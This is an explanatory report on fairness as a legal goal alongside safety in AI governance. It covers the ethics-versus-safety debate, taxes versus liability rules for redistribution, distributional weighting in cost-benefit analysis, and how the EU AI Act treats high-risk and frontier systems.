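# Fairness Among People as a Legal Goal Alongside Safety in the Governance of Advanced AI

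## What fairness and safety mean in law, and how they can help or hinder each other

Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence (AI) try to protect people from serious harm and to see that people share the technology's gains and losses fairly. One decision can affect both aims. In 2026, for example, the US company Anthropic supplied its model Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations because the model was so good at breaking into computers. Such a restriction protects people whose bank or hospital an attacker might have reached with the model's help. It also gives the chosen organisations a tool that their rivals cannot get, and those left out may never learn why.

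Most safety debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, while many fairness disputes concern simpler systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or welfare claims. In both cases, it matters whether a duty falls on the organisation that builds a system (the developer) or the one that uses it in its own activities (the deployer).

### Safety and the kinds of fairness

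Safety means protecting people from serious harm that AI systems cause through accident, misuse or loss of control. A diagnostic model that misses tumours causes harm by accident. A fraudster who clones a voice misuses a model. Loss of control would mean that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Safety Paradox*, a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, report a continuing dispute over whether "safety" refers to harms that society already suffers or to future threats to human survival. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, point out that the companies building frontier models mostly define safety narrowly. Their published safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain no threshold for discrimination.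 A statute that copied those thresholds would therefore not cover a biased hiring tool.

Fairness is harder to pin down, partly because lawyers use the one word for several different things.

Distributive fairness is a justifiable, though not necessarily equal, division of AI's benefits and burdens among people. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) includes income, education, political influence, environmental burdens and safety among the things a society has to divide. A law that makes AI safer for some people than for others therefore raises a distributive question even if nobody's income changes.

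Procedural fairness means reaching a decision in a fair way, which includes giving notice, reasons and a chance to contest the outcome. In *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, Naudts and Vedder start from the idea that a fair procedure is not arbitrary. They test automated welfare and hiring decisions against three meanings of "arbitrary": unpredictable, unconstrained by rules laid down in advance, and lacking a rational justification. An AI system can pass all three tests quite easily, because it applies its rules consistently and can find a correlation to justify almost any distinction between people. It could pass them and still shut the same groups out of jobs. Consistency also has drawbacks, as in Naudts and Vedder's example of an automated system that fines every speeding driver alike, including one rushing to a hospital.

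Discrimination law deals with part of that gap. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age, as when an employer sets its software to reject women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Software that marks down every gap in a work history may have this effect, because more women than men interrupt their careers to raise children, and the case will depend on whether the employer can justify the criterion. European lawyers call the two kinds direct and indirect discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful discrimination of either kind that arises from an automated system.

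Corrective justice is the repair of wrongful loss. It concerns the relation between the person who did the harm and the person who suffered it, regardless of their wealth, so a millionaire injured by a faulty medical model has a claim. A poor worker who loses a job because a competitor lawfully automated has no claim in corrective justice, though distributive fairness may give that worker a claim to public support.

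Fairness has many meanings, and Naudts and Vedder class it among the "essentially contested concepts", ideas that people agree on in the abstract but keep disputing how to use properly. Borrowing from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, they explain that everyone accepts that like cases deserve like treatment, but people need a further standard to tell which cases are alike, and that standard varies with their politics.

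Bygrave (2025), in *Fairness as crowd-pleaser*, argues more sharply that the word is popular because it is vague. Legislators who disagree can all vote for "fairness", and they have little reason to define it, since a definition would break up the agreement. Its meaning can also drift. When a US government department published its "Fair Information Practices" in 1973, fairness meant a balance between individuals and the organisations that kept records on them. In European data protection today, it mainly protects the individual. Bygrave still finds a core meaning in the word, which is that decision-makers must take every relevant interest into account, so that no single interest overrides the rest. This constrains decisions but gives a company little guidance in advance, which may be one reason the drafters of the EU AI Act left the word out of the operative provisions and wrote of fundamental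 rights instead.

### Four relations between the two goals

The same rule can serve both fairness and safety. For example, a duty to test a model before release may reveal that it can design pathogens and that it tends to mark down Black job applicants. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that safety researchers and ethics researchers both work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, auditing and weak governance. At least one company, the chipmaker NVIDIA, covers both goals in its risk framework, which according to Silva and Oduro lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" among its dangers and sends such cases to an ethics committee. Fairness may also contribute to safety over the longer run. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that social and political damage from today's systems could make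 other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle, though it describes possible mechanisms without estimating the size of their effects. However, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that under weak or coercive governments, demands for transparency can become a means of surveillance.

*A safety rule can burden some people more than others.* Several papers that Silva and Oduro reviewed found that filters that block toxic language can harm speakers of African American English. Coldicutt and colleagues describe the same pattern in the supply chain, where cameras that protect workers at a dangerous site may depend on low-paid workers elsewhere who labelled the training images. Both safety measures may still be justified, but it remains open whether their designers could have spread the burden better, or owe something to the people who bear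 it.

*A fairness rule can increase danger.* If a regulator requires a cancer-screening model to perform equally well for every group, a developer can comply by making it miss more cancers in the group it used to serve best. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". Suppose a model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another. Cutting the higher rate to 80% closes the gap, but it leaves ten more cancers undetected for every hundred in the first group and helps nobody in the second. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose that developers instead guarantee a minimum rate for every group, which raises the lower rate without reducing the higher one. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) concludes that requiring equal accuracy can also hurt the disadvantaged patients, even where the groups differ only in how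 much it costs to improve the algorithm, because doctors who care about both their patients and their reimbursement change when they use the tool.

Sharing can also increase danger. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a treaty-based body to develop advanced AI, acknowledges that admitting researchers from every country may weaken security. It proposes that all members share in the benefits while only a few people work on the most advanced systems. As with levelling down, much of the conflict between fairness and safety comes from how a particular rule is drafted.

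Fairness and safety compete for money, staff and political attention. If an agency with twenty investigators sends fifteen to inspect frontier laboratories, it has five left for complaints about biased lending. This would happen even if the two sets of rules were compatible.

### The legal tools

Regulation sets duties in advance, and an agency enforces them with fines or bans. Legislators can write regulation to serve safety, fairness or both. Discrimination law works mostly after the fact, through complaints and lawsuits by people who have lost a job or been denied a loan.

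Liability serves both fairness and safety by making someone pay for harm. Compensating the victim is a form of corrective justice, and the prospect of having to pay gives companies a reason to take care. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the defendant was careless, while under strict liability the defendant pays whether or not they were careless.

Governments can also use tools that don't change how AI systems are designed. They can tax AI profits and spend the revenue on people who gained little. They can also own shares in AI companies, perhaps through a public wealth fund, which is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to the population as services or payments.

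Access rules determine who may obtain a model or the chips that run it. Governments write some of these rules, such as export controls, and companies write others. In a restricted release, for example, a developer gives a model only to chosen users because it thinks general access would be too dangerous. Benefit sharing instead extends AI's gains, or access to AI, to people or countries that do not own it.

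### The dispute between "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

Researchers had argued for years about which harms from AI deserved attention, but in spring 2023 the argument became a public quarrel. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and passed over existing harms. In May leading scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

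The ethics camp's best argument is that it can point to harms with known victims, such as artists whose work companies took without payment and content moderators with post-traumatic stress, and to the firms whose decisions caused them. Legislators can act on such harms at once. Gebru and colleagues asked for compulsory disclosure of training data and for builders to answer for what their products do. They also objected to describing AI as an agent in its own right, because this draws attention away from the people who built it. A *Nature* editorial of June 2023, which the AI Now Institute excerpted as *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, also warned that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists decide which risks count.

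Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, gives the other camp's best argument in reply to that editorial. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on tolerable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. Even at that limit, a one-in-ten-million chance of eight billion deaths is 800 expected deaths. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger therefore needs far stronger evidence than someone who wants to investigate it. One objection is that any wild claim could then deserve attention if the imagined disaster were large enough. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such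 as human extinction at 5%.

These arguments conflict less than the tone of the debate suggests. Price's principle shows that catastrophic risk deserves serious work, but not that biased lending deserves less, and he wants one community to handle both. The main disagreement is over whether attention to one kind of harm drains attention from the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that it does into steps and finds gaps between them. Talk of extinction may not have caused the rush of investment, since the success of ChatGPT would explain both the investment and the fear. Even if it had, more investment need not mean less effort on present harms. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could reduce that effort.

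*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for such distraction in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risk, about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The existential items made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which stayed higher than concern about existential risk throughout. In the second experiment, readers of the existential items did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. However, the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment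 did not reproduce it.

That is good evidence against a simple account of how individuals think, but much weaker evidence about institutions, because a ministry's budget is fixed in a way that a survey respondent's capacity for worry is not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions.

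Counts of papers give only a partial view of research. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety research therefore grew without shrinking ethics' share, although these figures can't show how much ethics would have grown otherwise. The two groups of papers shared little subject matter. Only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their titles or abstracts, partly because the study's definitions assigned most work on social bias to ethics.

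Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have little to do with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of collaborations in their network of authors stayed within one field, and that about 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at 3,555 papers and judged that 95.4% neither engaged seriously with the other field nor combined its concerns with their own. A legislator who takes advice from only one field is unlikely to hear how a proposed rule would affect the other's goal.

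## Should safety rules also aim at fairness, or should taxes do that work?

Legislators can write fairness into the safety rules themselves, for instance by making AI companies pay more than the cost of the harm they cause because their shareholders are rich. Or they can design safety rules purely to reduce harm at the lowest total cost, and use taxes and public benefits to share out the gains and losses. Weisbach (2024), in *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, describes it as a widely accepted result that redistributing income through legal rules costs more than doing so through taxes.

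### Kaplow and Shavell's argument

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, start from a point that supporters of redistribution often make. Income tax discourages work, because people keep less of each extra dollar, so governments redistribute less than they would ideally want. A legal rule that takes money from people because they earn a lot discourages work too. If the courts take 1% of high earners' income on top of a 30% tax, those earners keep 69 cents of each extra dollar, exactly as they would under a 31% tax. The legal rule is less efficient than the tax because it also distorts the conduct it governs.

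In their main example, everyone takes part in an activity that can cause accidents. Under ordinary strict liability, injurers pay for exactly the harm they do, and each person bears $1,000 in expected accident costs (precautions, harm suffered and damages paid, minus damages received). A legislature then raises damages for rich injurers and lowers them for poor ones. A person with no income now bears $500 and a person earning $100,000 bears $2,000, with everyone else in between. The rich take too much care and the poor too little, so the average cost rises to $1,250 if incomes are spread evenly over that range. The government also taxes income above $10,000 at 20% and tops up lower incomes by 20% of the shortfall.

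The legislature could instead go back to ordinary strict liability, pay $2,500 to people with no income, and, for every dollar people earn, either reduce that payment by 21.5 cents or charge 21.5 cents in tax.

| Person and rule | Accident costs | Tax or benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income, damages vary with income | −$500 | +$2,000 | +$1,500 |
| No income, damages equal harm | −$1,000 | +$2,500 | +$1,500 |
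| $100,000, damages vary with income | −$2,000 | −$18,000 | −$20,000 |
| $100,000, damages equal harm | −$1,000 | −$19,000 | −$20,000 |

Both people are as well off as before. They keep 78.5 cents of each extra dollar under either arrangement, so the switch gives them no reason to work more or less. But the government now collects $8,250 per person instead of $8,000, because people no longer waste $250 per person on badly chosen precautions. It can return that money and leave everyone better off. An AI regulator would create the same kind of waste if it required tests that cost more than the harm they prevent just because the companies' owners are wealthy.

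Kaplow and Shavell also give practical reasons for redistributing through taxes rather than liability rules. An income tax reaches the whole population, while a liability rule reaches only the few people involved in lawsuits, and some of those plaintiffs will be richer than the defendants. When a corporation pays damages, its customers and workers may bear part of the cost. Damages that a court meant for an AI company's shareholders could raise subscription prices.

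This argument, however, covers only part of fairness. Kaplow and Shavell address the overall distribution of income and wealth, and expressly leave aside payments that people deserve. A tax rebate does not resolve the complaint of a job applicant whom an employer rejected because of her race, and a higher benefit payment does not give a welfare claimant the reasons for a refusal. Discrimination law, procedural fairness and corrective justice therefore need separate arguments for or against them.

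### When a rule can do what an income tax cannot

Sanchirico (1997), in *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity*, drops the accident example's assumption that everyone is equally good at avoiding accidents. He agrees that damages should not depend on the defendant's income. But courts could raise or lower damages for everyone, which would move money between groups if some cause more accidents than others. If well-off people cause more accidents, higher damages take more from them than from the rest. Nobody can reduce these payments by earning less, so the double-distortion objection doesn't apply.

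Sanchirico starts with damages equal to harm and asks what a small increase would do to social welfare. The effect is

a × cov(v, p)

where v is a person's well-being, p is the probability that the person causes an accident, and a measures how much the government cares about equality. The covariance is positive if better-off people tend to cause more accidents. No cost appears in the formula because total costs are at their minimum when damages equal harm, and the first small step away from a minimum costs almost nothing. Some adjustment is therefore worthwhile unless the covariance happens to be exactly zero. In Sanchirico's numerical example, the best level of damages is about 145% of harm. He deliberately gave that population a negative link between earning ability and skill at avoiding accidents, and did not present it as a calculation for a real economy.

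Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, accept that such adjustments are possible but doubt that anyone could use them. Suppose rich people's yachts collide with poor fishermen's boats, and some yacht owners are clumsier than others. Sanchirico's reasoning could then call for lower damages, to help the clumsier yacht owners, and higher taxes on the rich to compensate the fishermen. Whether damages should rise or fall depends on how earning ability relates to skill in avoiding accidents, and nobody can observe either directly. This is a persuasive practical objection. Sanchirico's method is even harder to apply to AI, where the injurer is usually a company, because lawmakers would have to know how the company's safety record relates to the incomes of its owners, workers and customers.

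An income tax applies after the market has set people's pay, but a new machine can change that pay. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) model a government that can tax income but can't see people's underlying skills, and ask whether it should also tax firms that use a new technology. If robots push low wages down relative to high ones, a robot tax narrows the gap before the income tax applies, so the income tax doesn't have to redistribute as much. But the robot tax also reduces output, because firms buy fewer robots.

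Costinot and Werning derive a formula for the best tax on robots from quantities that economists can estimate, without modeling the whole economy. These include how robots affect wages at different points of the pay distribution and how people's work responds to their pay. Using US evidence on industrial robots and the existing income tax, they estimate that the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

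Those figures don't apply to language models, which may affect different jobs. If AI lowered high wages more than low ones, the same reasoning would support a subsidy. In either case, the government could set the tax or subsidy without changing its safety standards, so the result is a better argument for considering a wider range of taxes than for putting redistribution into safety law.

### Transfers that never arrive

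Kaplow and Shavell's comparison works only if the tax system actually changes. In their example, the person with no income is no worse off under ordinary strict liability because the government raises the benefit payment from $2,000 to $2,500. If the legislature changes the liability rule but not the payment, that person loses $500. Weisbach notes that the result assumes this adjustment, and that several critics doubt it is politically feasible.

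Kaplow and Shavell discussed politics briefly in 1994. They thought courts were unlikely to redistribute much without legislators noticing, and pointed out that legislatures control much of the relevant law anyway. This argument is strong against a judge who wants to correct the tax code through damages awards, but weaker for AI regulation, where an agency may have the power to write a testing standard but not to tax, and where a majority that agrees on a safety bill may split over who should pay.

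Revesz (2018) argues in *Regulation and Distribution* that decades of gridlock in the US Congress make it unrealistic to leave the problem to tax policy. Presidents have issued executive orders about the distributive effects of regulation, but these languished because nobody was responsible for enforcing them. Revesz therefore proposes a standing interagency body to address serious harm that regulation does to particular groups. A main case is a community that loses a large part of its jobs. Such a body could help people who lose out from an AI rule without changing the rule, though it would need money and legal powers.

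Liscow (2018), in *Is Efficiency Biased?*, argues for changing the rules themselves. Efficiency analysis values a benefit by what people would pay for it, and rich people can pay more. If a regulator could protect the customers of only one of two banks from AI-assisted fraud, this analysis would tend to favour the bank with the wealthier customers. Liscow supports efficient policies only if the poor are compensated or the policies systematically benefit rich and poor equally. Where taxes and transfers do not offset a rule's bias, he recommends, in a passage quoted by the online law review Jotwell, "explicitly inefficient rules that treat the rich and the poor alike".

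Choi replies in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* that a policy serving the rich is hardly biased if the rich also pay for it. Under Liscow's definition, even a law that protected all property equally would count as biased, because the rich own more property. The criticism is fair, so a regulator has to look at who pays for an AI safety rule as well as who gains from it. But the criticism offers little to a poor person who pays for a rule and never receives the offsetting transfer. These transfers could become harder to finance if AI shifts income from wages to profits, which is one reason some people favour public wealth funds.

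No common tax authority can make the transfer across borders. Suppose a US rule delays a medical model that hospitals in Nigeria would have used. Americans may be safer, but Nigeria can't tax them to compensate its patients, and proposals for international benefit sharing are still a weak substitute for a tax system. US regulators may also leave the patients' loss out of their main estimate. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), US guidance from 2003 told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and to report effects abroad separately.

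### Harms that money cannot repair

All the accident costs in Kaplow and Shavell's example are sums of money. Revesz argues that tax policy is ill suited to compensating people for serious environmental, health and safety harms. A general benefit for low earners does not target patients whose tumours a diagnostic model missed, and no payment can reach a patient who has died. If a legislature cares who receives protection, it has to address that in the safety rule, perhaps by setting a minimum detection rate for every group, as Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed.

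This doesn't justify every expensive protection proposed on behalf of the poor. People often accept small risks for money, as when they take a more dangerous job for higher wages. A poor household might sensibly prefer $500 in cash to a safety feature that costs $500 and prevents very little harm. The case for considering distribution in safety rules is strongest when a risk is large or falls heavily on people who had no chance to refuse it.

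### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

Regulators can also take distribution into account without changing the form of the legal rule. Before issuing a major regulation, US agencies usually add up its costs and benefits in dollars. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts each dollar the same, whoever gains or loses it. Distributional weighting gives more weight to dollars gained or lost by poor people, on the ground that an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one.

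OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) gave agencies a formula for this. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The weight for an income group is

w = (US median income / group's median income)^1.4

The exponent, 1.4, is OMB's estimate of how quickly the value of money falls as income rises. For a group at half the US median income, the weight is 2 to the power 1.4, or about 2.64, so a $100 cost counts as $264. For a group at twice the median, it counts as about $38. With an exponent of 1, the poorer group's $100 would count as $200, and with an exponent of 2, as $400.

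The circular applied the formula to groups, not individuals, and asked agencies to measure income after taxes and transfers where they could. The weights would therefore shrink if the tax system did more to narrow the income gap. The method was optional, and agencies that used it also had to show the traditional estimate. OMB told them not to apply the weights to the value of lives saved. Agencies already put the same value on preventing a death regardless of the victim's income, typically $10 million to $12 million in 2022, even though poorer people can afford to pay less for safety. In OMB's view, that common value already includes an income weight.

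Kaplow and Shavell's argument also applies to distributional weights. Suppose a rule costs people on median income $200 and gives $100 to people at half the median. The weighted benefit is $264, which exceeds the cost, so the rule passes. But the government could have taxed the first group $200 and given the second far more than $100, without discouraging work any more than the rule does. Kaplow and Shavell point out that economists had made essentially this objection as early as 1979. Its strength again depends on whether anyone will enact the tax.

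The US government used the new guidance only briefly. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. Cordes (2026), an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, confirms that the government rescinded the circular. Ten months after the order, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) still defended the idea.

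The same order told agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, but it exempted regulations that concern national security. An AI safety rule against cyberattacks by foreign states might qualify for that exemption, but a fairness rule against biased lending almost certainly would not.

### Weighing the goals or putting safety first

Some rules can serve both safety and fairness. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, recommends narrow procedural duties, such as thorough documentation and clear accountability, built on existing law. Good records can help a court trace the cause of an accident or find discrimination, and they don't cost innovators much. But they don't settle whether a regulator should hold back a dangerous model that could also help poor patients.

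If the regulator weighs the two goals against each other, a large enough gain in fairness can outweigh a small loss of safety, but the regulator then has to estimate the danger. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and might prevent an AI disaster that would kill a million Americans. At $11 million a life, the disaster would cost $11 trillion, so the rule's benefits cover its cost if it lowers the probability of disaster by about 1 in 11,000. If the whole cost falls on people at half the median income, OMB's weights raise the required reduction to about 1 in 4,200. If it falls on people at twice the median, 1 in 29,000 is enough. The choice of who pays therefore changes the threshold about sevenfold, which is a lot for most regulations. But researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by much more than that, so the regulator's choice of estimate will often determine the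 result, whoever pays.

OMB advised agencies not to leave out an effect just because it was very uncertain, though it urged particular care with highly speculative ones. It also showed how to present a decision without settling on one number. In its example, a fully effective regulation that prevents missed days of work or school breaks even if each day is worth $50, but if the regulation is only 10% effective, each day must be worth $500. An AI regulator could publish the break-even probability in the same way, so that people who disagree about the danger could see what their disagreement implies for the decision.

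This method works less well for very large disasters. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people, then at the same value per life, reducing its probability by one in a billion is worth about $88 million. When such a small reduction is worth that much, weighing begins to resemble a rule that always puts safety first.

Under strict priority, the regulator follows that rule openly, picking the safest option and considering fairness only when two options are equally safe. The best reason for this is that people can correct an unfair distribution later but can't undo extinction. The rule also prevents a company from bargaining away a safeguard by promising jobs. Its defenders can disagree about the probability of catastrophe, as long as they agree that it is above zero and that the rule would lower it.

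For the same reason, strict priority for safety can require almost any sacrifice. A one-in-a-billion improvement in safety would justify keeping a medical model from every poor hospital, and the patients who died without it could not be compensated later either. Those deaths may not even count as losses of safety if the law defines safety as protection from harm that AI causes. The rule also doesn't settle what to do when experts disagree about which option is safer. They may disagree, for example, when withholding a model from attackers would also withhold it from the people defending hospitals and banks.

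A legislature could soften the rule by giving safety priority only above some level of risk, such as Price's very crude limit of one in ten million, borrowed from aviation. But then an expert who puts the risk at one in five million would give safety absolute priority, while one who puts it at one in twenty million would weigh safety against fairness. If the legislature instead weighed safety against fairness at every level of risk, the same fourfold disagreement would change the amount worth spending on safety by a factor of four.

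## The EU AI Act: one law for safety and fundamental rights

The European Union (EU) covers both safety and fairness in a single law, the AI Act. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, presented the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market.

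According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, the Act's purposes under Article 1 are to improve the internal market, promote trustworthy AI, support innovation, and protect health, safety and fundamental rights. These rights are the ones in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They include non-discrimination, privacy and a fair trial, so they cover discrimination and much of procedural fairness. The Charter also contains some social rights, such as health care, but no right to a share of AI's profits. Article 1 doesn't rank its purposes, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to make a change that would make a model fairer but less safe.

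The rest of the Act pursues these purposes through separate sets of duties. It bans a few uses, imposes detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, makes companies tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, and sets rules for general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces the high-risk rules to EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product against fixed requirements before selling it. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations. As a result, a biased welfare system and a model that can help someone build a weapon fall under different chapters.

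### A system that ranks benefit claimants

Suppose a city's welfare office receives more applications for income support than its staff can process on time, so it buys a system to rank them. The company that built the system is the developer (the Act's "provider"), and the welfare office is the deployer.

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because it is used in one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include hiring, education, policing and public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, describes a system almost identical to the welfare office's and classifies it as high-risk, because the order of the queue affects whether and when people get their money.

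A tool can be high-risk even if an official makes the final decision. One that flags applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if an official investigates every flag, since a flag can delay or suspend a payment. A tool that only picks which official will handle a file is not high-risk. The difference between exempt and high-risk tools is sometimes slight. A chatbot is exempt if it tells the official a claimant's age, but high-risk if it answers legal questions about that claimant's eligibility. A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt because the official is assumed to read the relevant parts as well, which a busy official may not do.

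Once the ranking system is classified as high-risk, Article 9 requires its developer to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through a single process. This process continues throughout the system's life and covers risks from foreseeable misuse. The developer might find, for example, that the system places people with incomplete records at the bottom of the queue, and that many of them are homeless.

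Under Article 10, the developer must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. If officials processed claims from one district slowly in the past, a model trained on their decisions may learn to do the same. The developer must try to correct such patterns. It must also tell the welfare office how the system's performance varies between groups.

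Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. The official in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the developer must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to carry out the specified measures. As the deployer, the welfare office must assign competent staff, follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. It could do all that and still give each official two minutes per file, which is hardly enough time to question a ranking.

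The duty most directly concerned with fairness falls on the welfare office itself. Before it first uses the system, it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* reproduces the required contents:

- how, for how long and how often the office will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they may suffer
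- how people will oversee it
- what the office will do if the harm occurs, including how claimants can complain

The office then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the system, or the office to consult claimants first. The office may reuse an assessment from a similar case, including one by the developer, and it has to update its own only when it thinks something has changed.

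Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use high-risk AI in any area of Annex III except critical infrastructure. Anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price their life or health insurance must also do one. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants doesn't have to, although its system is also high-risk and a rejected applicant may lose as much as someone refused public benefits.

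An assessment can also miss people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. The ranking system might treat women and migrants, each taken as a whole, no worse than anyone else, yet rank migrant women last. An office that listed "women" and "migrants" as separate groups would not notice this. Lawyers call this problem intersectionality, and *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether Article 27 protects rights adequately in light of it.

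National legislatures may be able to fill some of these gaps. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so member states can demand closer scrutiny before public bodies use a system. But the developer's duties are the same throughout the EU, because their main purpose is to let AI products circulate freely. If that reading is right, a country could require its welfare offices to consult claimants but could not require the developer to meet a stricter bias standard.

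The office must tell the claimant that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her, and under Article 86 she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. These rights provide procedural fairness in the sense of notice and reasons. Liability law still governs compensation for wrongful loss.

### Why testing for bias conflicts with privacy

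Suppose 1,000 people apply for income support, 200 of them from an ethnic minority, and the system sends 500 applications to the fast queue. If 440 of those come from the majority and 60 from the minority, 55% of majority applicants get the fast queue but only 30% of minority applicants do. The welfare office can't see this gap unless it knows applicants' ethnicity. Deleting ethnicity from the system's inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a postcode or a first language can reveal much the same information.

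But a file that records the ethnicity of everyone who claims benefits is dangerous, because a thief could publish it or an official could use it to discriminate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, therefore restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, political opinions, union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can test for bias against women or older people without a special exception.

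The original AI Act made an exception that let developers of high-risk systems, but no one else, use sensitive data to test for bias. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of other systems and models. The reason given is that bias can also arise from what deployers do, and in tools outside the high-risk category. The new Article 4a allows this use only where it is strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The organisation must secure the sensitive data, limit access to it, keep it from other parties, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

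These conditions protect claimants' privacy, but some of them make testing harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop the welfare office from giving its ethnicity data to the system's developer, who has the duty to look for bias, or to an independent auditor. The office can now run the test itself because the exception has been extended to deployers. But Article 4a expressly does not require deployers to do so, and an office that suspects the result would be embarrassing has a reason not to run the test.

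Deletion is also a problem, because a system can become biased again after an update or when different people start applying. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the rule assumes a short test followed by a correction. It suits AI agents poorly, because they pursue complex goals with little human supervision and may change their behaviour as they take on new tasks. Anyone checking an agent for ethnic bias every week would need to keep the data or collect it again each time.

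### A frontier model under Articles 51 to 55

The Act regulates frontier models according to their abilities, whatever their use. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a threshold a hundred times lower, 10^23 operations, helps to identify general-purpose models. Under Article 52, the developer of a model with high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission.

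The duties in Articles 53 and 54 don't depend on how dangerous a model is. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most advanced models. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

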